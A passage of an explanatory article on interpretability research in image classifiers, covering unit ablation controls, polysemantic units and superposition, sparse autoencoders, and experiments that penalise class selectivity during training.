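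One could also add a disturbance along a random direction in the layer, scaled at every position to the chosen unit's output. This would match the size of each deletion, whereas the random rotations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* matched only the average size over a layer. It could again produce negative outputs. Every control has side effects, so it would be sensible to use at least two and trust a result only if they agree.

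### A checklist for published results

Kousar and Zia end with a protocol for deleting blocks. For units, a reader can ask:

1. What replaced the deleted output, and did the result hold with a second replacement value?
2. Did the researchers delete several random sets of the same size from the same layer, and report how much the damage varied?
3. Did they test a disturbance of equal size?
4. Did they choose the units and measure the damage on different pictures?
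5. Did they compare the same pictures before and after, give an interval, and correct for every unit and class they tested?
6. Does the result depend on whether one uses accuracy, rank or loss?
7. If they claim that a deletion did no harm, how small an effect could they have detected, and did they also delete the unit together with others?

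## Finding out what an unselective unit contributes

If deleting an unselective unit lowers accuracy more than the controls do, the network relies on that unit, but the drop doesn't show what the unit computes. Measuring the drop for each class narrows the possibilities a little. If the deletion mostly lowers accuracy on "cat" and "car", the unit might detect something that cats and cars have in common, or two unrelated things, one in cats and one in cars. Its output might also mean little by itself but form part of a pattern across many units that later layers use.

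### Shared features and polysemantic units

Some unselective units are easy to describe. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) describe a filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A class selectivity index would score the filter lower for responding to several classes, although "animal torso" describes it well.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues in detail that a family of units in an early layer of the ImageNet network InceptionV1 detects curves. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated a picture that activated one unit, that unit gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started. The incoming weights make each unit respond to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer curve, and the units that receive the output detect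 shapes such as circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow this explanation, the resulting units behaved much like the originals. Like the edge detectors discussed earlier, curve detectors probably have low class selectivity. Researchers can learn what these units are for by studying the weights, whereas deletion alone would show only that they matter.

Other units, called polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate it, and these contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than anything that cats and cars share.

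"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many units that also have other jobs. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. This could save units, because if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can work out from the units' combined outputs which one is there. A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so it could represent more features than it has units.

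Deleting one of those dog units would remove part of the dog signal and part of the car signal. The resulting damage to each class could look exactly like the damage from deleting a unit that detects a feature dogs and cars share.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas in its title. A layer can have polysemantic units even if it has enough units to give each feature its own, as in the three-unit example below.

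### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists say that cells have mixed selectivity when they respond to combinations of variables. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could still decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for it. Morcos and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their finding that selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

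Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that cells with more than one job must be common. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled cells in the prefrontal cortex, so if each cell had only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, distinguish linear from nonlinear mixed selectivity. A cell's selectivity is linear if its response is a weighted sum of the variables, and nonlinear otherwise. The difference matters for rules like "exactly one of a and b is present". Suppose one cell outputs 1 for a, another outputs 1 for b, and the next stage outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of the two is above a threshold t. The sum is 0 when neither is present, so t can't be negative. The weights for a and b must each be above t, so their sum is also above t, and the next stage wrongly outputs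 "yes" when both are present. A third cell that responds only to a and b together solves the problem, because a + b − 2(a and b) is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* makes the same point about decoding, but adds that the brain may have nonlinear ways to read its cells.

It is still unclear how common nonlinear mixed selectivity is. Tye and colleagues concluded that mixed selectivity is "ubiquitous" and present even in object recognition (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2024). But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only a limited amount of the nonlinear kind in those two brain areas. Image classifiers can build nonlinear combinations because they have many layers with a ReLU after each, but the brain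 recordings don't show how much the classifiers depend on such combinations.

### A pattern across three units

A network can identify every class without any selective units. In a small example, unit 1 responds to cats and cars, unit 2 to cars and dogs, and unit 3 to dogs and cats. The patterns are therefore (1, 0, 1) for a cat, (1, 1, 0) for a car and (0, 1, 1) for a dog. To score a picture for a class, the network multiplies each unit's output by that unit's value in the class's pattern and adds the results.

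| Picture | Outputs | Cat score | Car score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right class always scores 2 and the others 1. Yet each unit has a class selectivity index of only (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33. Setting unit 1 to zero gives:

| Picture | Outputs | Cat score | Car score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
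| Cat | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The cat picture is now tied between cat and dog, the car picture is tied between car and dog, and the dog picture is unaffected. An experimenter would correctly conclude that unit 1 matters for cats and cars, but might then look for something cats and cars share, when the unit only serves to complete two patterns.

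The result here also depends on the replacement value. If unit 1 always outputs its mean, 2/3, or any other constant between 0 and 1, the network classifies every picture correctly. Units 2 and 3 still produce a different pair of outputs for each picture, so no essential information is lost. The ties come from setting unit 1 to zero, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

### Deleting a direction instead of a unit

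In a code like this, it makes more sense to delete the combination of units that carries a feature. Let h be the list of a layer's outputs and v a list of weights, one per unit, whose squares add up to 1. Then

h′ = h − (h · v) v

where h · v means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. This number is the layer's activity along the direction v. The formula sets it to zero and leaves the activity at right angles to v unchanged. With v = (1, 0, 0), it simply deletes unit 1. To hold the activity at some other value c, one subtracts (h · v − c) v instead. In a convolutional layer, one applies the formula separately at each position in the feature maps.

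In the example, take v = (1, −1, 1)/√3. The activity along v is 2/√3 for the cat and 0 for the car and the dog, so this direction has a class selectivity index of 1 even though no unit scores above 0.33. Deleting it doesn't change the car or dog outputs at all. The cat's outputs become

(1, 0, 1) − ⅔ (1, −1, 1) = (⅓, ⅔, ⅓)

which gives a cat score of 0.67 and scores of 1 for car and dog. The network now gets the cat wrong and nothing else. Deleting unit 1, 2 or 3 can't do this, because each of them contributes to two classes.

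The more obvious choice is the cat's own pattern, (1, 0, 1)/√2. Deleting that direction also changes the car's outputs, to (0.5, 1, −0.5), because the cat and car patterns share a unit. The car is still classified correctly, but a ReLU unit can't output −0.5, so later layers in a real network would receive a value that never occurred in training.

Deleting a direction removes one feature without disturbing others only if the layer represents that feature as a weighted combination of units and the other features' patterns are all at right angles to the direction. This is possible with three patterns in three units. With superposition, a layer has more features than units, so deleting one direction usually disturbs other features a little. If a layer represents a and b separately, no direction in that layer represents "exactly one of a and b", because that feature exists only after a later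 layer combines them.

One also has to find the right direction. The random rotations described earlier produced directions that mix many features, and deleting those did less damage to particular classes than deleting units did. The DeepMind study doesn't settle whether better-chosen directions, ones that are selective but aren't single units, matter more. Morcos and colleagues define the "single directions" in their title to include combinations of units, but they deleted only units and tested random directions only by adding noise.

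### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi looked for useful combinations of filters with a dataset of more than 60,000 pictures labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and materials to objects and scenes. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter. They tested the weights on two tasks, deciding whether a picture contains the concept and marking where it is. They compared each combination with the best single filter for the same concept, choosing that filter on the training pictures and testing it on separate ones.

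In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 88.1% of concepts when detecting them and 75.7% when marking them. In the first layer, the figures were 87.8% and 91.6%. Even for simple concepts such as colours, the combination sometimes scored up to four times as high as the best filter. Most of the concepts on which it did worse had few training pictures or involved very small objects. Since a single filter is a combination with one non-zero weight, these failures reflect the difficulty of learning the weights and don't show that the concept belongs to one filter.

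However, marking a concept didn't require all 256 of the layer's filters. Accuracy peaked with the 16 most heavily weighted filters for objects, eight for materials and object parts, and 128 for colours.

Filters were also shared between concepts. In the marking task, about 15% of the first layer's filters were each the best filter for at least 20 concepts. Much of this sharing is inevitable because that layer has 10.7 concepts per filter. In every later layer, though, many filters were never the best for any concept, so the concepts were spread very unevenly across the filters.

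These combinations would be natural candidates for deletion, but concepts can overlap. In the concept-detection task, the weights for "bedroom" and "headboard" had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Deleting the bedroom direction would leave the headboard direction with √(1 − 0.90²), or 44%, of its length. If the network then failed to recognise bedrooms, it would be hard to tell which of the two concepts it had needed.

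Fong and Vedaldi showed that one can read a concept from a combination of filters. They didn't delete anything, so their results don't show that the network uses that combination. A layer might carry information about headboards that no later layer uses.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, did delete what they found, although they deleted sets of units and not directions. Their method starts from one picture and traces groups of connected units, or circuits, through the network:

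1. Choose units whose response to the picture is in the top 1% of their responses to all pictures.
2. Set one of these units to zero and measure how much each unit in the next layer falls.
3. Keep the next-layer units that fall unusually far and that also tend to respond to the same pictures as the first unit.
4. Repeat from the units just added until there are no more connections to follow.

One picture can produce many circuits. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17, including circuits for sky, flags and a clock.

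Kwon and colleagues tested whether these units matter by setting them to zero in three transformers. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen units. Two of the transformers, ViT and Swin-T, are ordinary image classifiers. The third, CLIP-ViT, compares pictures with text, so it classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits best.

| Accuracy | ViT | Swin-T | CLIP-ViT | Average |
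|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 76.6% | 81.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Random units deleted | 77.2% | 81.3% | 59.8% | 72.8% |
| Circuits deleted | 58.5% | 36.9% | 23.8% | 39.7% |

Deleting the circuits reduced performance by 33.85 percentage points on average, while deleting random units reduced it by 0.81. For CLIP-ViT alone, the drops were 38.4 and 2.4 points. The convolutional networks gave similar results. In a 50-layer residual network, deleting the circuits lowered the average score before softmax from 17.2 to 6.4. Deleting random units lowered it to 15.7, and deleting an equal number of units from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1.

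The comparison with random units overstates how special the circuits are. The method starts from units that respond unusually strongly to the picture, so zeroing them disturbs the network more. Equally active units from outside the circuits would be a fairer control. Even then, heavy damage would show only that the units matter for the picture, and "flags" could still be the wrong name for what they compute.

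Two of the examples bear more directly on unselective units. In one, a circuit for wheels appeared in pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, as one would expect of a feature shared by several classes. In the other, the residual network had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball, and setting a circuit for soccer-ball patterns to zero raised the score for the correct breed. This is only one picture, but it links the circuit to a particular mistake, which a general fall in accuracy can't do.

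### Sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec needs people to label concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns directions from a layer's activity without labels. If x is the list of outputs at one position in the layer, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

where z is a list of feature activities, usually much longer than x, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Training minimises the difference between x̂ and x plus a penalty on the average size of the numbers in z. The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given input, so a few active features have to account for the whole list. Each feature has its own column in W₂, which is the pattern of unit outputs that the feature adds when it's active.

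In the three-unit example, an autoencoder could learn a cat feature that computes max(0, (h₁ − h₂ + h₃)/2), where h₁ to h₃ are the three units' outputs. This value is 1 for the cat and 0 for the car and the dog. The feature's column in W₂ would be (1, 0, 1). Deleting the feature subtracts that pattern from the cat's outputs and leaves the car's and the dog's unchanged, even though the patterns overlap. The projection formula instead removes activity along v from every picture that has any.

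In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tried this on a convolutional network that classifies aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder turned the last stage's 768 outputs at each of 49 positions into 8,192 features, and the rebuilt outputs captured 99.8% of the variation in the originals. Some features had recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma picked eight of these by hand and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

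Each test set one feature to zero, rebuilt the layer's outputs and ran the rest of the classifier. Rebuilding introduces small errors, so Sharma measured the damage relative to rebuilt outputs with no feature deleted. A second control deleted a random feature. A separate experiment compared blurring the area around the patch, up to three by three patches, with blurring a random area of the same size.

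| Disturbance | Fall in the right class's score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen feature deleted at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature deleted at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |
| Region around the patch blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random region blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The features therefore pointed to parts of the picture that mattered, but deleting a single feature never changed the classifier's answer. The most damaging deletion, of a feature for the wings and engines of Boeing 747s, lowered the score by only 0.237. Sharma concludes that the classifier probably spreads its evidence over several features and positions. This is plausible, and deleting groups of related features would test it. The comparison with blurring adds little support, because blurring a region affects every feature that depends on it.

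The random-feature control is also weaker than it looks. The penalty keeps most features inactive on most patches, so deleting a random one will often change nothing. A size-matched control would be fairer.

The features weren't fully interpretable either. The landing gear feature also responded to engines, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. So the autoencoder didn't solve the problem of polysemantic units, although its features may still be easier to describe than the units.

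### Are learned features the network's own?

A sparse autoencoder learns to describe a layer's outputs using few active features. Its training doesn't depend on what later layers do with those outputs. In the three-unit example, it could describe each picture with two active features, which are the units themselves, or with one active feature for cat, car or dog. The penalty is lower for the second description because it needs less activity. The autoencoder would learn the same features even if unit 1 really detected something that cats and cars share, such as the shine of eyes and headlights, and the network had no separate cat feature until the next layer, because the layer's outputs would be the same.

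More varied pictures, such as cats with their eyes closed, would help to separate these cases. It would also help to train several autoencoders from different starting weights, to see whether the same features return, and to train one on a classifier with random weights. Features that appear just as readily in the untrained classifier can't be something the trained one learned. Sharma studied one autoencoder on one layer of one classifier, so the aircraft results can't show whether the same features would return or whether the classifier learned them.

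Directions that researchers find by searching can also mislead, because a layer has a fixed number of units but infinitely many directions. If researchers fit a direction to separate cats from everything else and then delete it, recognition of cats will probably suffer whether or not the network treats that direction as a single feature. Testing on new pictures helps rule out lucky choices but doesn't solve this problem. A better control would be to fit directions to arbitrary groups of pictures in the same way, delete those, and check whether deleting the supposed feature causes more specific damage.

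Units are a reasonable place to start, even if some features are spread across them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which single units in vision networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of units, but the random rotations showed that deleting units does more damage to particular classes. There is good reason to expect a difference, since the ReLU acts on each unit separately.

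The most useful way to test an explanation of a unit is to use it to predict which new pictures the network will classify less accurately after the unit is deleted. If the unit detects wheels, deleting it should reduce accuracy on pictures of vehicles with visible wheels, but not on pictures of the same vehicles with their wheels hidden. Deleting a polysemantic unit should reduce accuracy on unrelated groups of pictures. If the unit only contributes to a pattern of activity across units, descriptions of the pictures that excite it will predict the effect of deleting it poorly, and deleting a well-chosen direction should have a more selective effect than deleting any of the units that make it up.

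## Training networks without selective units

Deletion removes a unit after the network's other weights have been trained alongside it. Even if accuracy falls, training might have found a solution that didn't use the unit. Deletion therefore can't show whether the network had to learn selective units, or whether it would have classified better without them. Answering these questions requires changing how the network is trained.

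### A penalty on selectivity

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added the average class selectivity index to the loss:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − αμ

The first term is the usual loss. The sum runs over the classes c, y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. In the second term, μ is the mean selectivity,

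μ = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U_l) Σ_u SI_u

where SI_u is the index of unit u, U_l is the number of units in layer l, and L is the number of layers. The number α sets the direction and strength of the effect. Training lowers the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training.

Suppose the probability on the right class is 0.5, μ is 0.35 and α is −1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04. If a change to the weights lowered μ to 0.22 and the probability to 0.45, the loss would fall to 0.80 + 0.22 = 1.02, so training would tend to produce such a change. With α at −0.1, the same change would raise the loss from 0.73 to 0.82.

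The method works because the index changes smoothly as the weights change, so the training program can calculate which way to adjust each weight. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer before averaging over layers because later layers have more units, and a layer of 512 units would otherwise count eight times as much as a layer of 64. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

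They trained an 18-layer residual network, ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, they trained the 20-layer ResNet20 and a version of VGG16. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

### Lowering and raising selectivity

Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.57% to 53.60%, or about 203 more of the 10,000 test pictures. At that point, α was −1 and mean selectivity had fallen from 0.35 to 0.22. Every strength from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy, so the gain isn't a lucky result from one setting. The other networks tolerated large reductions without improving:

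| Network | Selectivity without penalty | Selectivity with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

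An index of 0.01 means that a unit responds only about 2% more strongly to its top class than to the average of the rest. A network of such units has no hidden unit resembling a cat neuron, yet ResNet20 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when trained this way. In the published version of *Selectivity considered harmful*, the penalty raised a 50-layer network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by about one point.

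The small losses are stronger evidence that selectivity is unnecessary than the improvements are that it is harmful. Many kinds of penalty help a network classify new pictures by preventing it from fitting the training pictures too closely, which could explain some of the gain on Tiny ImageNet.

Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested. Accuracy fell clearly even at the weakest setting, an α of 0.1, and was about 25% at an α of 5.0. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ordinary training produces about as much selectivity as a network can have before its accuracy falls.

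They tested three other explanations for the damage:

- The reward produced many dead units in ResNet20. They replaced the ReLU with a "leaky" version that lets through a fraction of each negative total, which allows such units to recover. No dead units remained, but accuracy hardly improved.
- A unit can get a high index by staying silent for nearly every picture. But at an α of 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points, most of its units still responded to over 80% of the pictures.
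- The reward might tie each unit to whichever class it happened to favour first. But nearly all units changed their favourite class at least once during training, and introducing the reward gradually over the first epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures) did about as much harm.

A simpler possible explanation for early layers is that the reward discourages the network from learning edge detectors, which have low class selectivity. Consistent with this, rewarding selectivity in only the first three layers immediately lowered accuracy. However, so did rewarding it in only the last three layers, where one might have expected it to help.

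### Could the units still distinguish the classes?

A network can lower the selectivity index of its units without losing any information. Unit A in the earlier toy network outputs 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else, which gives an index of 0.80. Adding 1 to every output would change these values to 1.9 and 1.1 and lower the index to 0.27. The next layer could cancel the extra 1 by adjusting its biases. A penalty on the index might therefore just make units more active all the time.

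Leavitt and Morcos made checks that bear on this, although they introduced them to show that the results didn't depend on one measure. One check used precision, which is the share of the pictures that activate a unit most that belong to the most common class among them. They used as many of these pictures as there are test pictures in a class. Adding a constant to a unit's output doesn't change which pictures activate it most, so it can't change precision. The penalty lowered precision as well as the index, and it had a similar effect on mutual information.

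They also trained networks with a penalty on d′, which measures how well a unit's responses separate one class from others. It is usually the difference between two average responses divided by the spread of the responses, so adding a constant to every response doesn't affect it either. The results were similar, so units in the penalised networks do seem to distinguish the classes less well.

### Selectivity in combinations of units

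The information might also have moved from single units to combinations of units. In the three-unit network from the previous section, each unit has an index of only 0.33, but one direction responds only to cats. A penalty on the selectivity of single units could push a network towards this kind of code, and the next layer could still read out the cat signal with suitable weights. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

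One test used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two layers. It finds a weighted combination of units in each layer so that the two outputs correlate as strongly as possible over the same pictures, then finds further pairs. If one layer is a rotated copy of the other, every combination has a perfect match and the distance between the layers is zero.

Two networks always differ somewhat because of their random starting weights. For each penalty strength, Leavitt and Morcos therefore measured the distances between all 190 pairs of the 20 penalised networks. They compared these with the 400 distances between a penalised network and an unpenalised one. If the penalty only rotated the selectivity into combinations of units, the two sets of distances should be similar. But the distances to unpenalised networks were larger at every strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except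 the weakest in ResNet18.

This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the layers, but it does not rule out that some selectivity remained in combinations of units. The baseline is also incomplete because it covers only pairs of penalised networks. If unpenalised networks differ more from one another than penalised ones do, that could explain some of the extra distance.

The other test searched for hidden selectivity directly. For each layer, a program looked for the set of directions with the highest mean selectivity index. The set had as many directions as the layer had units, and they had to be at right angles to each other so that the program couldn't choose the most selective direction repeatedly. The program found the directions using one set of pictures and measured their selectivity on another.

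The best directions were always more selective than the units, as expected, since they were chosen for selectivity. But their selectivity fell as the penalty grew stronger. This is better evidence that the penalty reduced selectivity in general than the CCA result is.

The test could miss a few very selective directions because it averages over all directions. In a layer of 256 units, 20 perfectly selective directions and 236 with a selectivity index of zero would have a mean index of only 0.08. The index also requires non-negative outputs, so the researchers shifted each direction's outputs until the lowest was zero. A single picture with an unusually low output therefore raises the shifted outputs for all the other pictures, which lowers the index.

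The evidence is weakest in the last two convolutional layers, where the best directions were about equally selective whatever the strength of the penalty. Much of the selectivity may therefore have moved from single units to combinations of units. This is expected near the output, because the class scores are weighted combinations of the last hidden layer's outputs and have to separate the classes.

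Experiments that penalised selectivity in only some layers also suggest that it matters more in later layers. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised it in only the first three layers, accuracy improved in ResNet18 and hardly changed in ResNet20. When they penalised it in only the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a percentage point, and only with a weak penalty, while ResNet20 lost accuracy.

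### Unnecessary for learning, or unused?

In a post about this research, Meta AI (2020) compared studying selective neurons to studying a car's exhaust to find out what propels the car. The exhaust is related to the car's speed but doesn't drive the car. Meta AI argued that if networks without cat neurons can recognise cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons.

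That conclusion goes too far, because ordinary networks may still rely on selective units to recognise cats even though training with a penalty can produce an accurate classifier with little selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that penalised networks may learn different solutions from ordinary ones.

Deletion tests whether a trained network uses a unit, while the penalty tests whether a network can learn without such units, so their results can differ without contradiction. Deleting the bed unit made an AlexNet much worse at recognising youth hostels, so that network used the unit, but another AlexNet might have learned to recognise them without one.

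The authors also limit their conclusions to convolutional networks trained to classify images. They note that the results might depend on peculiarities of the standard datasets and might not hold for more natural pictures or other tasks.

### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues studied how selectivity develops to find out why networks learn it at all if it is unnecessary. The team, which included Leavitt and Morcos, trained ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset and measured every unit's selectivity after each epoch. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer residual network with an initial layer followed by four groups of layers.

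Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four groups. It then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three groups, but stayed high in the last.

The researchers also deleted units at different stages of training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, deleting selective units did more damage in the early epochs than in later ones, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. This pattern was less clear in the second group. Random deletions did about the same damage throughout training.

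In all three groups, though, deleting random units did more damage than deleting selective ones at every stage of training, although selective units mattered more early in training than later. In the last group, however, deleting the selective units first did more damage throughout training. This is some of the clearest evidence that selective units can matter more than average for overall accuracy, at least near the output of a large classifier. But deleting the most selective units together may exaggerate the difference if many of them are copies of one another.

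To test whether the early rise helps the network learn, Ranadive and colleagues applied the selectivity penalty at different times. They penalised only the first three groups, mostly with an α of −20:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, and kept on | clearly lower, with no full recovery after 60 epochs |
| From the start, off after four epochs | lower at first, recovered by epoch 20 |
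| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | similar to a network without the penalty |

Suppressing selectivity therefore did much harm only at the start of training. In two smaller residual networks, a penalty applied from the start also did more harm than one applied later. With an α of −1, the strength that worked best in ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, the timing made little difference.

Ranadive and colleagues think that a network is almost linear early in training, meaning that its later layers compute little more than weighted sums of what the early layers output. They think this because the outputs of early and late layers were much more similar in the first few epochs than afterwards. They speculate that early layers might then learn crude class detectors, which later layers can use as a shortcut until they develop better features. If so, many of the selective units in the early and middle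 layers of a trained network are left over from the start of training, which would explain why they exist and why deleting them has so little effect.

The claim that early selectivity is "essential to successful training" is stronger than the results support. The network that lost its selectivity for four epochs recovered once the penalty was removed. A network can therefore learn well without the early rise in selectivity, although it learns later.

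The harm from penalizing selectivity may come from the strength of the penalty rather than from lower selectivity. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that guesses has a loss of about ln 1,000, or 6.9. With an α of −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds another 7, so at the start of training the penalty would be about as large as the classification loss. Rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also lowered accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues take this as a sign that the network naturally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but the same result would also be expected if any strong disturbance early in training were harmful. Testing an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to classes would help decide between these explanations.

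Another complication is that the original method calculates selectivity separately for each batch of training pictures. Leavitt and Morcos used 4,096 pictures per batch for Tiny ImageNet, or about 20 per class. Ranadive and colleagues describe a standard batch of 256 for ImageNet, which on average contains pictures from only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, with just one picture for nearly 200 of those. If they also calculated the penalty per batch, it mainly discouraged strong responses to single pictures. The penalty did lower class selectivity measured on the full validation set, but losing strong responses to individual pictures could have caused some of the harm.

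The study still narrows the earlier conclusion. Networks can do without much of the selectivity in their early and middle layers once training is under way, and can tolerate a mild reduction from the start. Strong suppression from the first epoch makes learning harder. The experiments don't show whether the last group of layers needs selectivity, because the researchers never penalised it there.

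### Distorted pictures and newer networks

Selectivity may also affect robustness, which ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested penalised networks on pictures with distortions such as blur and noise. Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to these distortions but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and higher selectivity reduced that vulnerability. Whether a network works better without selective units therefore depends partly on the pictures it will have to classify.

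In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly observed selective units instead of training networks without them. Robinson (2025) found that specialised neurons resembling those in the brain can develop even in layers without a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, and that their development depends on training and not strictly on the network's design. This fits the idea that selectivity can arise while a network is still nearly linear, although Robinson measured similarity to brain responses, not the class selectivity index.

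*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examined "Rosetta neurons", which recur across different models. In larger language models, these neurons affected a narrower set of words, while the other neurons remained unselective. An average over all units, like the μ in the selectivity penalty, could hide this difference. The result doesn't show whether the larger models depended on their selective neurons.

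No one seems to have repeated the penalty experiment on a recent image classifier such as a vision transformer. Repeating it would first require a version of the index that allows for negative outputs, such as the one described earlier.
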